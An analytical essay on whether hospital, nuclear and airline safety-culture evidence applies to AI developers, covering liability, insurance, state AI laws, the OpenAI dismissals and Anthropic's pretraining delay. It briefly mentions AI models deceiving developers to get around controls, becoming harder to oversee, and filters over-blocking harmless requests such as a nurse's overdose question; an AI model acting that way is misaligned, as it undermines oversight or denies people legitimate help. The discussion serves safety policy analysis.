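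*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a project that tried to get intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, to follow five of those steps: washing hands, using full sterile coverings, cleaning the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin if possible, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. When the project began in 2003, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The researchers wrote to the hospitals' chief executives about this, and six weeks later 56 hospitals stocked it.

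Each unit chose at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work. The units put all the supplies on one cart and introduced a checklist. Except in an emergency, colleagues were to stop anyone who skipped a step, so a nurse could stop a doctor. Staff discussed daily which catheters could come out and saw their unit's infection figures every month. The units also ran a wider programme to improve their safety culture.

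Before the project, the units averaged 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use. Sixteen to 18 months after adopting the steps, they averaged 1.4. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The estimated overall reduction was 66% after adjusting for differences between hospitals.

The units had been reporting 695 infections a year, so a 66% reduction would prevent about 460. That would save perhaps as many as 160 lives a year and, at a typical estimate of $45,000 per infection, around $21 million. It is rather surprising that the hospitals hadn't already done this for the money. One reason is that they often didn't bear the cost of the infections. Until 2008, Medicare, America's public insurer for older people, paid hospitals extra to treat them.

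Pronovost and colleagues couldn't assign units to the project at random, because every team wanted to take part and to choose when to start. They also didn't have the money to watch staff insert catheters, so they don't know how closely staff followed the steps. The results show that a determined effort to apply known techniques can work very well, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the culture programme from that of the checklist, the cart or the disinfectant.

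### Would infections have fallen anyway?

English intensive care units tried to repeat the Michigan result between 2009 and 2011. *Matching Michigan*, by Bion, Richardson and colleagues, reports that the average infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48, almost exactly Michigan's final rate. But the units joined in four groups, and infections were falling just as fast in those still waiting to join. Infections that patients caught before they reached intensive care fell too, and the decline didn't speed up after staff had their training.

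If England had only compared its units before and after, as Michigan did, its programme would have looked like a success. Some of Michigan's improvement may therefore also have come from a wider trend. But some evidence suggests that the Michigan programme had a real effect. Pronovost and colleagues say that infections didn't fall this much outside Michigan at the time, and a later trial that randomly assigned hospitals elsewhere to the programme found that they improved faster than the trend.

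For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of them in the programme. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their work. In five it had strengthened efforts already under way, and in the other 11 it changed little. Only two units consistently used the checklist as intended, while inserting catheters. Even so, hygiene was mostly very good, including in the two units that hadn't joined.

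The British government had been promoting almost the same steps since 2007. It also made hospitals report certain infections, gave inspectors new powers, and in some places tied part of a hospital's income to following the rules. Many staff thought this was harsh, and some resented being told to match Michigan. Nobody knows exactly how much the earlier campaign contributed, but England's experience shows that a known technique can spread without a programme to change culture, and perhaps even through pressure that staff dislike.

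Culture still seems to have mattered within units. One junior doctor admitted inserting catheters with only a pair of gloves, because a senior doctor did it that way and made life miserable for anyone who objected. The junior doctor knew the correct technique, and the senior one presumably did too.

In the unit that changed most, staff assumed they didn't have much of a problem until they counted their infections. A senior doctor then asked experienced nurses to watch each insertion and interrupt if they saw a mistake. He and the other senior doctors had nurses watch them too, to show their juniors that the rules applied to everyone. Dixon-Woods and colleagues think agreement among a unit's senior doctors and nurses was perhaps the most important influence on how the unit responded.

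The original project probably relied on similar influences. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and Aveling, 2011) suggests that the units formed a close network whose members didn't want to fall behind each other, and came to see infections as a problem they could solve themselves. The organisers mostly persuaded and occasionally threatened. English units met only for training, so most had little idea what the others were doing and thought their own habits were normal.

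### A checklist that everyone fills in

In 2009, a study of eight hospitals around the world reported that the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist had cut deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. Before an operation, for example, the team members confirm the patient's identity and introduce themselves by name. Hospitals adopted the idea quickly, and from July 2010 those in Ontario, Canada, had to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

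*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 216,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of dying to a 3% increase, so the checklists may have helped a little, but they almost certainly didn't halve the number of deaths. A later study of children's operations in Ontario found no reduction in complications.

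Almost every large community hospital in Ontario reported using the surgical checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Many experts concluded that staff were filling it in without changing how they worked. HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed* quotes Urbach suggesting that one problem might be making checklists compulsory without winning hospitals' support. Lucian Leape, a leading expert on patient safety, told Newsday that hospitals need to change their culture and that the change has to come from their leaders.

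Another explanation is that surgical checklists were never as effective as the first study suggested. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) point out in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* that the first study found a larger benefit than all the items on the list could have produced together, and that hospitals had already been doing many of them for years. Staff also tend to use checklists for low-risk patients and skip them in emergencies, so a study that counts only operations with a completed checklist will make checklists look more effective than they are.

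Few of the critics seriously considered this second explanation. But we can't test whether culture matters if we credit it whenever a checklist works and blame its absence whenever one fails. The Ontario data allow a rough test. Urbach and colleagues assumed that hospitals that adopted checklists early were more enthusiastic about them, and found that these hospitals did no better than late adopters. Early adoption is a crude sign of enthusiasm, though, and some studies that combined checklists with team training found large benefits.

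Culture can help most when there is strong evidence for each step and many hospitals aren't following them, which was true of the catheter steps but not of the surgical checklist. Enthusiasm adds little to a checklist whose items don't work or are already routine. An AI developer with an excellent culture could likewise waste much effort on tests that measure nothing important, and one that reports passing every test may have achieved no more than Ontario's hospitals did.

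### When accidents cost the owner money

Nuclear power provides better evidence for the market view. From the late 1990s, about half of America's commercial reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared these reactors with those that stayed with the utilities, to separate the effect of the sales from nationwide trends. She found that safety had improved, if anything, at the plants that changed hands, even though they were producing more electricity and some people had expected the new owners to take less care over safety. Emergency shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell.

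Hausman explains that an idle reactor is very expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour would earn $1.2 million a day, most of it profit once the plant is running, because fuel is cheap. If a fault shut it for three months, the owner would lose about $108 million in revenue. Extra maintenance costing $2 million a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of such a shutdown by about two percentage points. A utility that can pass its costs on to customers has less reason to pay for that maintenance.

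The improvement itself is in some doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with this research's data and methods. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which lost statistical significance when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, the sales don't seem to have made the reactors noticeably less safe, which still supports the market view. This result may not apply everywhere, though. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied how reliably reactors ran, which is related to safety but not the same. He found that the effects of similar reforms varied widely between countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

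Writing for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) says her explanation relies heavily on a strong regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, and she doesn't conclude that owners can be left alone. A shutdown turns a small lapse into a large loss for the owner long before anyone outside the plant is hurt. She also warns that an owner about to close a plant for good might skip repairs, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. Plant owners also can't pay the full damages from a meltdown, as Tokyo Electric couldn't at Fukushima.

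AI developers face a somewhat similar loss when a fault takes a popular product offline. But no inspector routinely stops a developer from selling its models after a near miss in a test, so the lapses that matter most for safety may cost the developer almost nothing. The comparison suggests that the profit motive will protect the public when small failures are visible and expensive. Customers get reliable models under similar conditions.

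Airlines also lose a lot from accidents, yet they don't all take the same care. In a study of 35 American carriers between 1957 and 1986, the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, particularly if they were small. Perhaps airlines short of money put off maintenance or hired less experienced pilots, but bad management could also have caused both the losses and the accidents. If lack of money was the cause, a rich AI company may be safer than a struggling one with the same commercial incentives.

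### Measuring a culture

Workplace researchers usually measure *safety climate*, which is how seriously employees think their organisation takes safety. A survey might ask whether managers act quickly on reported hazards, or whether people break rules when a job is late. Climate is easier to measure than culture, though employees may not answer honestly if they think their manager will read the results.

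Workplaces with better safety climates generally have fewer injuries, but it is hard to tell which causes which. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined many earlier studies and found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. People who have just watched a colleague get hurt will probably rate their employer badly, so a simple correlation exaggerates how many injuries a good climate prevents. The most reliable predictor of injuries was whether employees thought managers were committed to safety, which fits what Dixon-Woods and colleagues saw in English hospitals.

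In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside listed organisational failure as one of four main sources of catastrophic AI risk. They argued that a disaster could happen even without a malicious user or a race between companies, citing Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They wanted developers to encourage staff to question decisions, use several independent layers of protection, and accept outside audits.

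One accident at OpenAI could easily have happened in a world where alignment is easy. Researchers were using human feedback to train an early language model to write more pleasantly, and a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward. The training method worked, but on the wrong target, and the model learned to produce sexually explicit text while the researchers slept. The accident did no harm, and someone checking the code or watching the training run could have prevented it without a better theory of alignment.

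### What doesn't transfer to AI

People find it hard to stay careful about a danger they have never seen, especially if it is mostly to others. Nurses see the patients who get infected, and pilots are on the planes they fly. But an AI engineer who skips a check may never meet anyone harmed as a result, and the most serious harms from AI haven't happened yet.

AI companies also disagree, internally and with each other, about what could go wrong. Intensive-care staff may argue about whether hats prevent infections, but they agree that infections are bad and can count them. At an AI lab, one engineer may fear extinction while another finds that fear ridiculous, and both may think a particular test is a waste of time for different reasons. Biologists can also lose respect for a laboratory's sensible rules when other rules seem excessive, such as having to wash their hands for 15 minutes after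 a small spill.

AI developers have inherited habits from universities and start-ups. University researchers share their work openly and rarely worry about what others will do with it, and start-ups try to launch products quickly and fix them later. These habits are hard to change once a company has grown. If a company mostly hires people who don't care about safety, a new policy from the chief executive won't do much. It may only produce more paperwork, as when carmakers designed vehicles to pass emissions tests and then pollute on the road.

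Established safety cultures also depend heavily on staff repeating checklists and drills until care becomes a habit, but nobody can write a checklist for a danger they don't understand. This is probably the best reason to doubt that hospital methods will work for AI as a whole, but it is much less convincing if alignment is easy, because then more of the work consists of known steps. A developer can routinely read samples of a grader's input, or check whether a test is connected to the internet. Labs would then be more like intensive care units than they are today, so the evidence from Michigan and England should apply better to them.

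### Grading the developers

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, publishes the AI Safety Index, the best-known rating of AI companies. A panel of experts grades each company on subjects such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and openness. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, got a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep extremely powerful AI under human control.

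The panel mostly judged published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Readers can learn from these whether a company has a policy for reporting concerns, but not what happens to an engineer who reports one. Companies also get credit for writing things down. A company that publishes nothing may be hiding bad practice or may be careful but secretive, though outsiders have no good reason to assume it is careful.

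Safety ratings of AI companies don't always agree. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how companies manage risk, gave Anthropic its top score, but that was only 35%. It ranked Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the AI Safety Index ranks Google clearly above Meta. Both ratings put Anthropic at or near the top, which is mild evidence that it takes safety policy more seriously than most. But Anthropic still made errors in its training and its hacking tests, and neither rating is proof that companies with better grades have fewer accidents.

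No study has yet linked an AI developer's culture to its accident rate, and one would be hard to do. The Michigan study covered 375,757 days of catheter use at more than 100 units, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and serious accidents are rare. Suppose three careful developers have three serious accidents between them in a year, while three careless ones have six. If both groups were equally safe, the careless group would still do at least this much worse by chance about a quarter of the time.

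Researchers would also have to agree on what to count. An infection has a standard medical definition, while an AI "incident" can mean anything from an invented quotation to an attack by hundreds of agents. They would then need to divide the count by some measure of use, such as the number of agents, because a company that runs a million agents will have more accidents than one that runs a thousand.

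Reporting is a worse problem, because careful companies find more of their own mistakes. Suppose a careful company has 10 accidents and finds 90% of them, while a careless one has 20 and finds only 30%. If both publish what they find, the public will hear about nine accidents at the careful company and six at the careless one. Hospitals have a similar problem. Bion and colleagues found that English units varied widely in how often they took the blood samples that reveal infections, and a unit that takes few samples will appear to have few infections. In Michigan, infection specialists from outside the intensive-care teams counted the infections, which made the figures more trustworthy. AI developers mostly count their own accidents and choose which to publish.

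### The dismissals at OpenAI

Because there is so little data, outsiders often judge a lab's culture by how it treats staff who raise concerns. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentions reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

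On 9 October, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

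The researchers give a different account. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the three also say that how the company talked about the dismissals may have made staff afraid to disagree openly about safety, and they urge OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

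Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A lab needs to enforce rules on confidential information, since thieves can use leaked research and security details, and a safety researcher can break those rules like anyone else. But a company that wanted to punish staff for being too frank with an evaluator could also accuse them of mishandling information. Both sides may be partly right, if the three broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less troublesome.

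The dismissals could affect safety even if OpenAI was justified. Most of its employees probably don't know exactly what happened either. An engineer who believes Korbak lost his job for talking to METR will be more cautious the next time an evaluator asks her an awkward question, even if she is wrong about why he was dismissed. OpenAI could limit the damage by telling staff precisely what they may share with evaluators, and by having senior managers visibly support people who share it. English nurses were more confident telling junior doctors to put on a gown and mask when they knew the senior doctor would back them up.

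## Is an internal safety culture worth its cost, or could outside rules do its work?

Outsiders find a lab's culture hard to judge and even harder to change, so many people would rather not depend on it. If courts, insurers, auditors and lawmakers made carelessness expensive enough, even a company with no interest in safety would have to be careful. This has some precedent in English hospitals, where infections fell under government pressure that many staff resented, and in the American nuclear industry, where reactor owners took care partly because a regulator could shut them down.

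### Making companies pay

Once the damages from a lawsuit would bankrupt a company, larger damages don't deter it any further. Friedman proposes *shared residual liability* to deal with this. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. American insurers already do something similar for the customers of an insurer that fails.

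Suppose three developers can each pay $400 billion, and one causes a $5 trillion accident. Under existing law, the victims could recover 8% of their losses. Under Friedman's scheme, they could recover $1.2 trillion, or 24%. The developer at fault would lose the same $400 billion either way, so its incentive to be careful wouldn't change. But its rivals would have a new reason to care how it behaves. If each developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such an accident in a given year, each can expect to lose $80 million a year from accidents caused by the other two.

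Friedman hopes this would lead companies to share alignment tools, agree on audits and set up joint insurance funds that charge safer members less. But a company might also take more risks if it expected its rivals to pay. His main answer is that the company would have to spend everything it had before its rivals paid anything, though he would consider an exception for a company close to a major safety breakthrough.

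The scheme is a good way to make companies care about each other's safety, but it does little to help them assess it. Friedman suggests setting each company's share with a formula based on things like computing power, model size and revenue, none of which a company can lower by reading its test logs more carefully. He also accepts that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable.

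Courts need evidence of what a company knew, and much of it comes from the company's own records. But the threat of liability can make those records less complete. If an engineer's written warning could be used in a lawsuit, the company's lawyers may prefer that she raise it by phone. Managers are then more likely to forget the warning, and courts will have more trouble finding it.

### Insurers, buyers and investors

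Insurance can reward a company for being careful before anything goes wrong. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives the example of cyber insurers, which charge less for good security and turn away customers whose security is poor. Owners of commercial buildings have also replaced roofs to get better rates. An insurer can inspect a roof, but it can't easily tell whether an on-call engineer would dare to stop an important test.

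Insurers have been wary of AI. Tomei and colleagues give several reasons, including unsettled law and the difficulty of seeing how a model works. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims from all of them at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. Some specialist insurers do cover AI, and since 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London have insured businesses against losses from faulty AI tools. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one source told the paper the figure was much lower.

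A $300 million policy gives a developer almost no reason to prevent a catastrophe. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the insurer expects to pay out $30,000 a year, so a developer that halved the risk would save about $15,000 on its premium. Insurance gives a much stronger incentive to prevent smaller and more frequent accidents. If the yearly chance of a $300 million claim were 5%, halving it would save about $7.5 million.

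Large customers can also make safety a condition of buying. The US Defense Department's contract with xAI, announced days after Grok praised Hitler, suggests that they don't always choose to. Customers also have to rely on a developer's claims unless an independent auditor has checked them.

Investors are another possible source of pressure. Tomei and colleagues value an investment at its expected return minus a penalty for risk, *λ* × *σ*, where *σ* is how widely the return could vary and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes that. Suppose an AI project has an expected return of 100 and a *σ* of 40, and spending 5 on safety would cut *σ* to 20. An investor with a *λ* of 0.5 values the project at 80 without the spending and 85 with it. In a boom, when *λ* might fall to 0.1, the values are 96 and 93, so the investor would rather skip the safety work. The expected return also leaves out harm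 to other people unless the company has to pay for it.

Tomei and colleagues don't claim that these methods are enough to protect the public. They want companies to disclose their risks in a standard form that insurers, buyers and investors could use. Those disclosures would still depend on people at the company looking for problems and being willing to report them.

### What the new state laws can see

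California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. New York allows only 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a similar law in Illinois.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they do so. These rules are useful because they turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company largely decides what to promise. Since it can be fined for breaking its framework, a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less, and people who care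 about safety would have to argue against that advice.

Most of the lapses of 2026 probably wouldn't have counted as reportable incidents under New York law. The definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this clearly raises the risk of such a disaster. The errors that let graders see models' reasoning don't fit the definition, and neither does the false tip to the Philadelphia police. It's debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face does.

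The 72 hours also don't begin until the developer decides that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip, so even if the law had covered it, the 72 hours wouldn't have begun until late September. Cutting the time limit from 15 days to three makes little difference when a problem takes ten weeks to find, and a company that never reads its logs may never learn of an incident it would have to report.

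New York's lawmakers seem to understand this. They wrote in the act that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

The fines are small. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company needs revenue of at least $500 million a year to count as a large developer, so even the smallest takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

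Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a first. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make payment depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

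Even a strict auditor can read only a sample. Suppose a company ran 1,000 tests last year, and ten had an unintended internet connection. An auditor who checks 50 at random has only about a 40% chance of finding any of the ten. An employee who remembers which tests the team set up in a hurry could point the auditor to them. The Illinois law encourages this with confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protection, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

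Amodei wants a federal law that would place outside evaluators in every frontier company, with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. Of these substitutes, embedded evaluators probably come closest to replacing culture, because they don't rely on the company to find and report problems. They would still learn much more if employees spoke to them freely, but the dismissals at OpenAI may have discouraged that.

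Laws also change more slowly than AI does. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Friedman warns that a rule covering only models above a fixed size may miss smaller ones that become just as dangerous. New York and Illinois have somewhat similar rules, which cover only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Until lawmakers update the laws, only the developer can decide to take care with a dangerous model below that threshold.

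### How rules can build a culture

Outside rules can also improve a company's culture. An engineer who wants to delay a launch has a stronger argument if she can say that the law requires a risk assessment, because she no longer has to persuade her manager to care. Preparing for an audit makes someone responsible for answering questions nobody used to ask. The answers can surprise people, as they did when one English intensive care unit counted its infections.

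After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect each plant and compares the results. Owners also share the cost of any accident too large for one owner's insurance, much as Friedman proposes for AI. A badly run plant could therefore cost every other owner money, and might turn the public against all of them. The companies had selfish reasons to create the institute, but it gave plant managers colleagues whose good opinion they wanted.

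Enforcing a rule doesn't always change habits. Staff can comply only on paper, as many experts think Ontario's hospitals did with the surgical checklist. Enforcement is more likely to change habits when inspectors look at what people do, and when staff think the rule makes sense.

A safety culture can also lead to better rules. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Employees who had stopped worrying about safety would have had little reason to sign.

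In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, Amodei writes that liability isn't enough to ensure safety by itself, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. This seems right to me as a matter of incentives, since a lawsuit can punish a harm that no lawmaker foresaw, while a law can require a precaution before anyone is hurt.

### What caution costs

Anthropic's latest delay shows some of what a lab gives up by having a careful culture. In November 2026 the company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this and that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its weights, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). American frontier companies are rarely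 more than a few months apart, so six weeks could use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

One of StanislavKrym's readers wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have recently finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody at the company would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't check, so they too rely on Anthropic's staff to speak up.

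The delay will probably barely slow AI down. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers that estimate slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

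Anthropic mainly wanted the six weeks for security and alignment work, so the short postponement of dangerous capabilities is a poor measure of their value. If that work prevents a theft, the delay could be well worthwhile even if it doesn't slow AI research.

Delay also harms people who would benefit from AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year, postponing this by two and a half days would lead to about 6,800 more deaths. To prevent as many deaths in expectation, the delay would have to lower the chance of a disaster that kills 500,000 people by about 1.4 percentage points, or the chance of one that kills all eight billion of us by about one in 1.2 million.

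People who think alignment is easy consider extinction through misalignment very unlikely, so for them a delay must be justified mostly by the theft and misuse it prevents. They can therefore reasonably object to long delays, but they have less reason to object to checks that take an afternoon.

Caution can also make a product worse. When a filter wrongly blocks a nurse's question about a drug overdose, she loses a useful answer, and the company may never hear about it. Staff who are praised for blocking dangerous requests but not blamed for blocking harmless ones will tend to make the filter too strict, so a good safety culture would count the harmless requests blocked as well as the dangerous ones.

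### Losing ground to a less careful rival

Decker argues that slowing the leading labs lets other companies catch up, and may replace today's leaders with companies that take more risks. One of his readers replied that the plan he was criticising would slow every company at once. That answers Decker's objection to a treaty, but his objection still applies to a company that slows down alone.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company. But by October 2026, more of Ramp's business customers were paying Anthropic than OpenAI, so the delay evidently didn't ruin Anthropic.

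Whether a delay is worth the risk depends on how likely it is to make a company lose the lead. One of StanislavKrym's readers suggested, as an illustration, that things might have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic is in front and 60% if somebody else is. If a delay would raise Anthropic's figure to 85%, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the lead is below 20%.

Easier alignment doesn't necessarily change this answer. If the figures were 99% for Anthropic, 97% for a rival and 99.5% after a delay, the threshold would still be 20%, though less would be at stake.

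Anthropic made a similar point about research in 2023, warning that too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying models far behind the frontier. The worry is fair, but a company can use it to excuse almost any decision to go faster.

Critics think Anthropic has done that. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, that it has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and that it is "not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The signatories include people who want to pause AI and people who want to speed it up, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

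Published ratings suggest that Anthropic is no less careful than its rivals, and the statement doesn't show otherwise. Its stronger point is that a company can be careful in its daily work and still take part in a dangerous race by pushing other companies to go faster. A reputation for safety can even help the company race by attracting investors and talented researchers.

Amodei partly accepts this. He writes that being in the lead gives Anthropic more influence on other companies' safety practices but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. The trade-off looks better if alignment is easy, since ordinary good practice would then prevent most of the danger and rivals could copy it.

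### Not knowing which world we are in

The costs and benefits discussed so far depend on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the signs of a bad scenario might come late and suddenly, and that a developer should therefore act as if it may be in one until it has enough evidence that it isn't.

A safety culture is partly a way to get evidence about whether alignment is easy. Suppose a company starts out 90% sure that it is. If alignment is actually hard, careful testing has a 60% chance of revealing a serious problem, while careless testing has a 10% chance. If alignment is easy, neither will find one. After a clean result, the careful company can lower its estimate of the chance that alignment is hard from 10% to about 4%. The careless company can lower its estimate only to about 9%, because it would probably have got a clean result even if alignment were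 hard.

Good testing may become more difficult, as Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

The obvious reply is that guarding against every possibility has no natural limit. Somebody can always imagine a model that behaves perfectly in every test and later harms people. No amount of testing could rule out such a model if it looked exactly like a safe one, so a company that insisted on certainty would never release anything. Its rivals would carry on, and people would go without the benefits of its models.

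This is a good argument against waiting for certainty, but it doesn't justify skipping tests that can distinguish easy alignment from hard. In the example, a second round of careful and independent testing would lower the chance that alignment is hard from about 4% to 2%, and a third to 0.7%. The company learns less from each round than from the one before, so at some point another isn't worth the delay.

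A company can limit its testing by deciding beforehand which results would make it stop and dropping any test that couldn't change its plans. It then needs people who will stop when one of those results comes in, even if a rival is about to launch.
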